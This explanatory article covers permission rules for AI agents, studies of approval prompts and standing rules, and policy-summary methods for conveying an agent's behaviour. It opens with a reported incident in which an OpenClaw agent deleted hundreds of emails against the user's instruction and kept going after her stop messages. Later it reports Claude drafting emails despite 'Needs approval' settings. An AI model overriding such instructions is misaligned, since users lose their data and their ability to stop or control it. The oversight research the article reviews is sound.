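Users who don't want to be asked before every risky action can give the assistant a standing rule, such as "never delete", that covers a whole class of actions. The models in Pochampally's test followed a written rule almost perfectly, but they had only just read it. An assistant in the middle of a long job may have lost the rule by the time it applies. This appears to have happened in February 2026 to an assistant used by Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab.

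### An instruction that disappeared

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle mail and run commands on its user's computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she told it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails, and removed hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

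Yue blames compaction, in which the agent replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the session outgrows the amount of text the language model can take in at once. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". Her explanation is plausible but incomplete, because she had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and said afterwards that she might have missed one.

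She sent the agent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone within about three minutes, but the deletions continued until she ran to the computer and ended the processes there. PC Gamer explains that the single word "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw checked for set stop phrases, and her messages apparently weren't among them, so they reached the model as ordinary conversation.

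Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its stop phrases, although the release notes don't mention Yue. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her messages. But a phrase still works only if it is the whole message, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list.

### Rules in the text and rules in the software

After the incident, the agent saved a "hard rule" to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the memory file survives compaction. That helps keep the rule from being forgotten, but the model still has to recognise that the rule applies and follow it.

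| Where the user puts the rule | Can compaction remove it? | What decides whether an action breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message | Yes | The model |
| A memory or instruction file | No | The model |
| A filter between the assistant and its tools | No | The filter, which may itself use a model |
| The account's permissions | No | The mail service |

If Yue's agent had had read-only access to her mail, it could have suggested deletions but not made any. She would then have had to delete the messages herself or change the agent's access, which is more work than typing "go ahead".

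A small test suggests that models can also miss a rule that is still in the text. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding assistant that turns a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/" into a check that the software enforces, and treats vaguer preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, as guidance for the model. The test compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. A separate model judged that a cautious developer would want to approve four of them. Claude Code, which had the developer's rules in an instruction file, asked about two of the four and made the other two without asking, although the file told it to get them reviewed. Hedwig asked about all four and about two more that needed no approval. The test had too few changes, and no real developers, to show how often models miss such rules.

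A software rule has a different weakness, because the software has to identify which actions the rule covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan built a filter that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, based on each tool's name, description and input format. Its labels for the main action matched human reviewers' for 90 of 100 previously unseen tools. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the filter failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the first figure to 11 per cent and raised the second to 7. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a typical household's error rate might be lower.

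Some tools, such as a terminal, can do almost anything and so don't fit any category. Yue's agent deleted her mail by running terminal commands. A filter that sorts whole tools must either count the terminal as a deleting tool, which would also block harmless searches, or let the deletions through. To block only the deletions, it would have to inspect each command.

### Judging consequences instead of commands

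Standing rules are useful because users know what they want to happen even if they don't know how software does it. Someone who has never seen a terminal can't judge a command, but can easily decide that an assistant must not spend money without asking. The same rule applies to shops, airlines and parking apps, and to tools the assistant discovers later. The user also decides once, at a quiet moment, instead of dozens of times in the middle of other work.

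Yan makes this argument and has tested part of it. Participants without a software background set rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it.

The study tests whether people who can already understand each action benefit from deciding in advance. All participants saw the same plain descriptions, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35", so the study doesn't test whether people judge consequences better than commands.

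### One simulated day under three systems

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a scripted assistant through a day of sorting mail, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. It proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set its four rules before the day began. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for this group.

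| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all required actions go ahead, so the groups that stopped more overreach didn't do it by refusing everything.

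The number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the rules that participants wrote saved only about two prompts per participant. The other five prompts saved were for actions outside the categories, which would have run whatever participants chose.

The time saving was also uncertain. After adjustment, using rules was 13 seconds faster, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Setting four rules took about 31 seconds, judging by the published totals, and a longer day would spread that time over more actions. If 400 actions a day had the same mix and took as long to judge, approving each one would take about 53 minutes and using these rules about 37, so neither would fit into 20 minutes.

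### Most of the rules were "ask"

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under an "ask" rule, the user gets a permission prompt for each action and still has to decide each time.

Over the simulated day, the 35 people with standing rules faced 245 cases of overreach, seven each. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

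They also approved these actions more readily than participants in the other groups. The table shows how often participants said yes when the assistant asked. The last column covers only participants whose rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
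| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of this gap could exist because people who chose "never" for private data didn't see those prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But the overall result counts the actions that "never" rules blocked, and it was still worse. The weaker protection came from the answers people gave to the prompts. If people with "ask" rules had approved overreach at the same 40 per cent rate as people asked to approve every action, standing rules would have stopped about 61 per cent of it, slightly more than the other two systems.

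It is unknown why they gave those answers, but people who had just set rules may have felt that the dangerous cases were already under control. Approval fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well, since people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, and the whole day took about two minutes. More relevant prompts didn't make people stricter either. With automated review, seven in ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven in 18 when every action needed approval, but people stopped no more of the overreach.

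### Why people avoided firm rules

Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about two examples in each category, such as paying a small fee for something they had requested and buying an extra they hadn't. For 66 of the 140 rules, the person had given different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those rules became "ask". Another 51 "ask" rules came from people who had wanted to be asked in both examples. Only 10 came from people who had answered "automatically" both times or "never" both times.

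So nearly half of the "ask" rules may reflect categories that were too broad. "Sending or publishing" covered both the reply to a dinner invitation and a public post about the user's travels, and no single firm rule handles both well. A firm rule for a broad category can also block actions that the user wants. The ten "never" rules for private data blocked 20 cases of overreach and nothing useful, because the day's tasks didn't need private data. The six "never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 cases of overreach and 11 actions that the user had asked for.

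Narrower rules would help. For example, a rule could let the assistant message a roommate without asking but require it to ask before messaging strangers. But each rule takes time to write, and users would need more of them. Narrower rules would also help less when people want to decide case by case, whatever the category. A firm rule would have been easiest to set for private data, but participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

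Yan suggests showing users example prompts from an "ask" rule before they choose it. For reversible actions, the assistant could also start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels, but this works only if someone is watching.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The experiment compared three systems that differed in several ways at once, so it can't show which difference made people more permissive. People with standing rules wrote the rules themselves, made decisions before the day began, used broad categories and saw a different selection of prompts. Giving some participants ready-made rules, while keeping everything else the same, would show whether writing the rules mattered.

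Recruitment is a smaller problem. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited 19 more only for the standing-rules group. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between that group and those who approved every action was 25 points, slightly larger than in the full sample.

The definition of overreach matters more. An action counted as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. A system that lets people accept useful suggestions would score badly on this measure. Participants' real money, files and messages also weren't at stake, so buying the lounge pass cost them nothing.

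An approval that contradicts what the person said beforehand is a better sign of a lapse. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule faced an overreach action after saying that the assistant should never do that sort of thing, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but a user who means "never" would be safer making it a rule. Participants also weren't aware of weaker protection. They felt firmly in control under all three systems, and their ratings did not differ reliably between systems.

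### Other ways to set a rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems and five products to see how users can set their own permissions. One proposal appears twice in the table because it offers two methods.

| How the user sets a rule | Proposals | Products |
|---|---|---|
| No way to set one | 5 | 1 |
| In ordinary language | 6 | 0 |
| By labelling information as private or public | 3 | 0 |
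| By choosing from a list, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 | 4 |
| By filling in a structured rule | 2 | 0 |
| By writing a program | 1 | 0 |

In the five proposals in the first row, AI predicts suitable permissions from the user's request or the situation. If someone asks for a summary of today's mail, such a system might allow reading mail and forbid sending it. This takes no effort from users but gives them no rule to check. Writing a rule in ordinary language is nearly as easy, and the rule can be as specific as the user likes, but AI usually has to translate it into something that software can apply. Hedwig shows users its interpretation of each rule and saves the rule only after they confirm it. If the translation is readable, checking it once may spare users many later prompts.

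Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Every proposal addressed at least one, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. This is a serious gap for standing rules, because a user who discovers that a rule is archiving school bulletins needs to change it that day.

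The products did better at letting people change their settings, but they didn't always follow those settings. In Claude's chat app, a user could set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking even when that action was set to "Needs approval", and Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. A draft does little harm, but no setting reliably made Claude ask first. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. The companies may have changed these products since.

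### Rules learned from past answers

An assistant can also work out a user's rules from earlier approvals and refusals. This avoids asking people to foresee future cases, which Yan's participants were reluctant to do. It also suits users whose wishes change. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced programmers, and 11 wanted their assistant to check in at important milestones. But people may need to work with an assistant for a while before they know which milestones matter.

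Hedwig learns with logistic regression, a standard method for turning several facts into a probability. It looks at 13 properties of a proposed action, including the size of the change, its sensitivity for security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. A high score lets the action go ahead silently, a middling one lets it go ahead with a line in the summary, and a low one makes Hedwig stop and ask. In its basic form, the method calculates

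p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of approval, the x's are the properties of the action, and the w's are weights. After each answer, the method adds η(y − p)x to each weight. The value of y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets how fast the method learns.

Suppose there is a single property with x = 1, its weight starts at 0 and η is 0.5. The predicted chance of approval starts at 50 per cent. Five approvals in a row raise it to 73 per cent, and a refusal after that lowers it to 65 per cent. The calculation treats an approval the same whether the user studied the change for a minute or clicked without looking.

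Such a system can therefore mistake fatigue for preference, much as Salerno and colleagues warned. When Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig, they treated an approval rate of at least 90 per cent as a sign that a developer wanted fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user, who approves 97 per cent of prompts, would meet that threshold. If an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them bad, a user who refuses every bad one and nothing else approves 95 per cent. A user who refuses only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, approves 99.3 per cent. Both users pass the threshold, and the less attentive one appears to want even fewer check-ins.

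A user who approves everything while working to a deadline might read the assistant's questions carefully the following week. If the assistant has stopped asking by then, the user can't correct what it has learned by refusing a request. There is still some reason to stop, since asking someone who approves everything achieves little.

Hedwig has some protection against this. Its software enforces hard constraints regardless of past approvals, and developers can inspect what it has learned and withdraw a single permission without losing the rest. It also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help it distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones. By contrast, Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update permissions from users' choices but give people no way to prevent or reverse the change.

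Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers, who don't get tired, so the test can't show what it would learn from a developer who does. They trained it on 20 invented decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, repeated three times. Over the 11 changes that followed, Hedwig checked in six times with the cautious developer and four times with the permissive one, who needed no check-ins according to the judging model. This suggests that Hedwig adapts somewhat and is, by design, slow to stop asking altogether.

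As a compromise, Yan proposes that the assistant look for a pattern in the user's past answers and suggest a narrow rule, which takes effect only if the user confirms it. After the user approves ten messages to the same roommate, the assistant could offer to message that roommate without asking, while still checking before it messages anyone new. A user who approves prompts without reading them may approve this one the same way, and the effects would last longer. The assistant could reduce that risk by saving its suggestions for a weekly list, so that the user reads them when no task is waiting for an answer.

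## Describing an agent's behaviour through selected examples

Hedwig infers a user's rules from past answers. A user can also infer how an agent tends to behave from a few of its decisions. An agent's policy is its whole way of choosing, and a policy summary is a short selection of decisions that conveys that policy. A global sufficient reason lists the facts that can affect a decision, whereas a policy summary only shows what the agent does and leaves the reader to find the pattern. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, describe providing such an overview as a key capability that intelligent agents lack.

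### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its examples

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action in its current situation, or state, and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that brings the most reward in the long run. Many such agents store an estimate called a Q-value for each action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the Q-value as the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

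Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these estimates to choose examples. Their algorithm calculates the importance I of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the best and the worst action a available there. A driver who can take either of two streets to the same place has little to lose, while one who misses a motorway exit may lose half an hour. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through simulations and keeps only the most important states, up to a fixed budget. It also shows a few steps before and after each one, because a single moment means little without its context.

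Suppose a mail assistant has the Q-values in the table, and the user has time for two examples. The numbers are made up.

| Email | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Archive: 5 | Keep: 4 | Reply: 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Client wants a confidential file | Ask the user: 8 | Ignore: 6 | Send: −40 | 48 | 2 |
| Supplier wants the same file | Ask the user: 8 | Ignore: 7 | Send: −38 | 46 | 1 |
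| Airline offer that ends tonight | Book: 20 | Ask the user: 8 | Ignore: 5 | 15 | 12 |

The newsletter and the client's request arrive first and fill both places. The supplier's request then replaces the newsletter, because it scores 46 and the newsletter scores 3. The airline offer scores 15 and is left out. The user sees the assistant refuse twice to hand over the same file, and never learns that it buys flights without asking.

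A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids such near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. The supplier's request is now compared with the client's and left out, because it scores 46 and the client's scores 48. The airline offer is compared with the newsletter, which is also a commercial mailing, and replaces it because it scores higher. The user sees one refusal and one purchase. However, this result depends on the order of arrival. If the two file requests came first and filled both places, the airline offer would be left out because it scores lower than either of them.

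Some later studies measure importance as the gap between the best and second-best actions. This suits agents that always have some terrible option, because comparing the best action with the worst would make every state look important. By this measure, the airline offer in the example ranks first and the client's request second.

### What the examples help people judge

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for different lengths of time and scored about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points on average. Forty people compared two agents at a time by watching a summary of each, made of five short clips, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

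The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips. If people were right 60 per cent of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play. Those opening clips misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version for the hardest pair of agents, but the two versions did not differ significantly for the other two pairs.

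People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. For one pair of agents in the first experiment, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary can't tell whether it was enough because they don't know what it omits.

Choosing the better of two players is also easier than supervising one, because a user who already has an assistant needs to know what it will put first when two aims conflict. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether summaries help users identify an agent's priorities, and whether explaining the individual decisions in a summary helps too. Reward decomposition explains a decision by splitting each Q-value into the parts contributed by different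 rewards. The value of 20 for booking the flight might consist of 14 for saving money, 9 for getting the user to a meeting and −3 for acting without permission. The agent uses the sum to choose its action, so the explanation is not made up afterwards.

One study tested 127 people with a simulated car on a motorway, and another tested 159 people with Pac-Man. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without a bar chart of the separate rewards. They then said whether the agent valued one of two aims more, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, or valued both equally.

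The bar charts improved accuracy in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no charts. Overall, charts with important moments did no better than charts with random ones. The combination looked most useful when an agent valued two aims almost equally, as in these two cases:

| What participants saw | Car: speed over changing lanes | Pac-Man: ghosts over ordinary pellets |
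|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and charts | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments and charts | 55% | 31% |

In the Pac-Man case, no group did better than chance, which is about 33 per cent with three possible answers. The groups were also small, and the uncertainty ranges of the better ones overlap. Septon and colleagues add that the charts may have suited the task too well. A chart of what the agent values nearly answers the question of what it values, but it would help less with a question such as whether the car brakes in time. Explanations of single decisions don't always help either. In earlier work that they cite, heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent added little.

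### Writing the summary in words

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in the agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it. Software first turns each step of the agent's behaviour into text, such as "facing a locked door, key to the left" followed by "move forward". The model reads 50 episodes in this form and writes ten summaries. The software then picks a summary of middling typicality, because the most typical ones tend to be vague and the least typical ones too specific. One summary described a short-sighted agent that kept going until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the right-hand wall.

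A later version of the work, *From Actions to Words* by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), compared these texts with summaries by experts, who were graduate students who train such agents. The generated texts covered 84 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84 per cent of the generated points, with a partial match counting as half. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls. However, the experts had watched only two minutes of video per agent, so they could have missed behaviour that the model described correctly.

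In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents. Readers of the text were not significantly more accurate than viewers of the clips for any of the three agents, although they were more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent.

One participant liked the text because the clips showed odd turns and "The summary explains why." The language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so its explanation was a guess, and a reader can't tell whether it was a good one. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) acknowledges that more abstract and fluent summaries are harder to check against the agent's behaviour. A clip can mislead by what it leaves out, but it does show something the agent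 did.

A summary can also help people without being rated much higher. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a 20-person study in which a new method of summarising teams of agents helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinated. Participants rated it higher only for completeness, and only slightly. A company that chose between summary methods by user ratings could easily choose the less helpful one.

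### Where good examples mislead

Two agents can behave identically in the important states and differently everywhere else. For example, two mail assistants might both protect the confidential file and book the flight, while only one archives bulletins from a child's school. Summaries limited to the two most important states would be the same for both assistants.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, studied this problem using three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 50,000 and 55,000. Despite this gap, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better player. Several thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed the frog leaping between logs.

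An alternative method, DISAGREEMENTS, follows one agent through the game and checks at each step what a second agent would have done. Where the two differ, it lets the second agent continue its own way for a few steps. It then ranks the disagreements by how much better one outcome is than the other, judging each outcome by the sum of both agents' estimates. In a study with 74 people, those who saw these disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs.

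In a second study, 45 people answered questions about the habits of simulated drivers. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for only one of two pairs, and part of that advantage was luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS was unlucky in the other pair. Its clips showed one driver on an empty stretch of road, where it could go fast and so seemed careless about keeping its distance. With only five clips, a single unusual one makes up a fifth of what the viewer sees.

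Even a representative set of examples has to pass through the reader's own way of generalising. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied methods that choose examples with a particular reader in mind. Such a method looks for the set T of k examples that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

where π is the agent's real policy, M is a model of how the reader generalises, π̂ is the policy that such a reader would infer from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Everything depends on M. One kind of reader expects the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar example (imitation learning). Another works out what the agent is after and then what it would do to get it (inverse reinforcement learning).

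In one study, 147 people received a summary and were asked to predict an agent's action in nine new situations. Some saw an agent that chose HIV treatments based on blood tests, with the diseases and drugs disguised, and others saw one that moved across coloured tiles.

| Who predicted | HIV treatment | Coloured tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% correct | 20% correct |
| People, examples chosen for imitators | 45% | 38% |
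| People, examples chosen for goal-seekers | 33% | 37% |
| Program that generalised as the method assumed | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Program that generalised the other way | 33% | 11–22% |

In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants said they had looked for similar cases, and examples chosen for imitators helped them more. In the tile task, 27 per cent described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described imitation and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The 20 or so who inferred a goal got 66 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for the imitators, but they may have been better at the task anyway.

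Some participants fitted neither model and decided that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colour of the tiles. Someone who sees an assistant decline a meeting at six on a Friday could similarly conclude that it protects evenings, Fridays or family time. All three rules fit that example, but they give different answers for a meeting at six on a Tuesday.

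### Mistakes that the agent does not recognise

If the formula for importance uses the agent's own estimates to select examples, a mistake in those estimates also affects whether the user sees that mistake. None of these studies tested this limit directly.

Suppose the mail assistant mistakes a school bulletin for an ordinary newsletter. It gives archiving a value of 5, keeping 4 and replying 2, so the bulletin's importance is 3. The bulletin announces that the school will close on Monday, so to the parent, keeping it is worth 5 and archiving it −30. Its importance would be 35 under the parent's values, more than twice that of the airline offer. But the assistant's values rank the bulletin with the junk mail, and it might be left out even if the budget rose from two examples to 40.

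HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does reveal other mistakes. If the parent doesn't want the flight, the assistant's value of 20 for booking it is badly wrong, but the gap is large, so the method displays the purchase. It is therefore good at exposing bad choices in situations the agent treats as consequential, but it hides them in situations the agent treats as routine, where an assistant is also least likely to stop and ask.

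Amir and Amir acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a poor agent may not recognise the states people would consider important. Their results give a faint hint of it. Participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. The researchers offer two possible explanations, that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values or that they had fewer skills to show. If inaccurate Q-values are the reason, summaries work worst for the agents that most need checking.

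Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents. A second assistant that recognised the bulletin would rate it as highly important, and a comparison like DISAGREEMENTS would pick it out. Both methods fail if the two assistants run on similar models and misread the bulletin in the same way. Ranking decisions by how hard they are to undo wouldn't help either, since the user can restore an archived email with a click. Showing a few randomly chosen decisions alongside the important ones would at least give the bulletin the same chance of being shown as any other email.

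Examples can also be chosen using the user's expectations, which don't depend on the agent's estimates. A paper on Bayesian summaries in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises importance-based methods for ignoring what the person already believes. A parent who expects school mail to stay in the inbox would learn more from the archived bulletin than from another protected file. To choose that example, the assistant would have to know about the expectation and recognise the bulletin as school mail.

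### From games to a day's decisions

An assistant built on a language model usually has no table of Q-values, so the importance scores would have to come from something else. The model could estimate how much better its choice was than the alternatives, but nobody has shown that such estimates are good enough for this purpose. An assistant also has far more possible actions than Pac-Man. It could nearly always do something disastrous, such as forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger, so the gap between the best and worst options would be huge for almost every email. The gap between the two best options would be a better measure of importance. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also need a measure of how similar two errands are, which is harder to define than the similarity of two positions in a maze.

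The format would have to change too. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls summaries unsuitable for tasks without visual input, such as those of personal assistants. Amir and Amir say only that such agents will probably need something other than video, such as a list of a situation's main features. A line such as "Airline offer, £180, ends tonight: booked without asking" would give these features and take a few seconds to read.

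The agents in these studies had finished learning. An assistant changes whenever its developer updates the model or the user adds a rule, so a summary from March may be wrong in April. A method based on DISAGREEMENTS could help by running the old and new versions on last month's mail and showing the user only the decisions that differ. The software would have to do this without sending or buying anything, so it could compare the versions' next actions but not always their consequences.

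It is also unknown whether selected examples would help users intervene. Participants chose between players, named an agent's priorities, matched summaries to videos or predicted an agent's next move. They didn't decide which actions to stop or which standing rules to set. Lage and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by task and type of summary, and the best group averaged only 45 per cent correct predictions. That would be a weak basis for deciding what an assistant may do unsupervised. People might do better with their own mail, though, because they know it much better than disguised HIV treatments.

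A fair test would give each participant an assistant that had handled a week of their real mail. One group would see 20 decisions chosen by importance, a second group would see 20 chosen at random, and a third group would see ten of each. All participants would then set rules for the following week, and the researchers would count how many unwanted actions those rules prevented and how many useful ones they blocked. The first week should include some mistakes that the assistant rates as trivial, because a summary based on the assistant's own estimates of importance is most likely to miss them.
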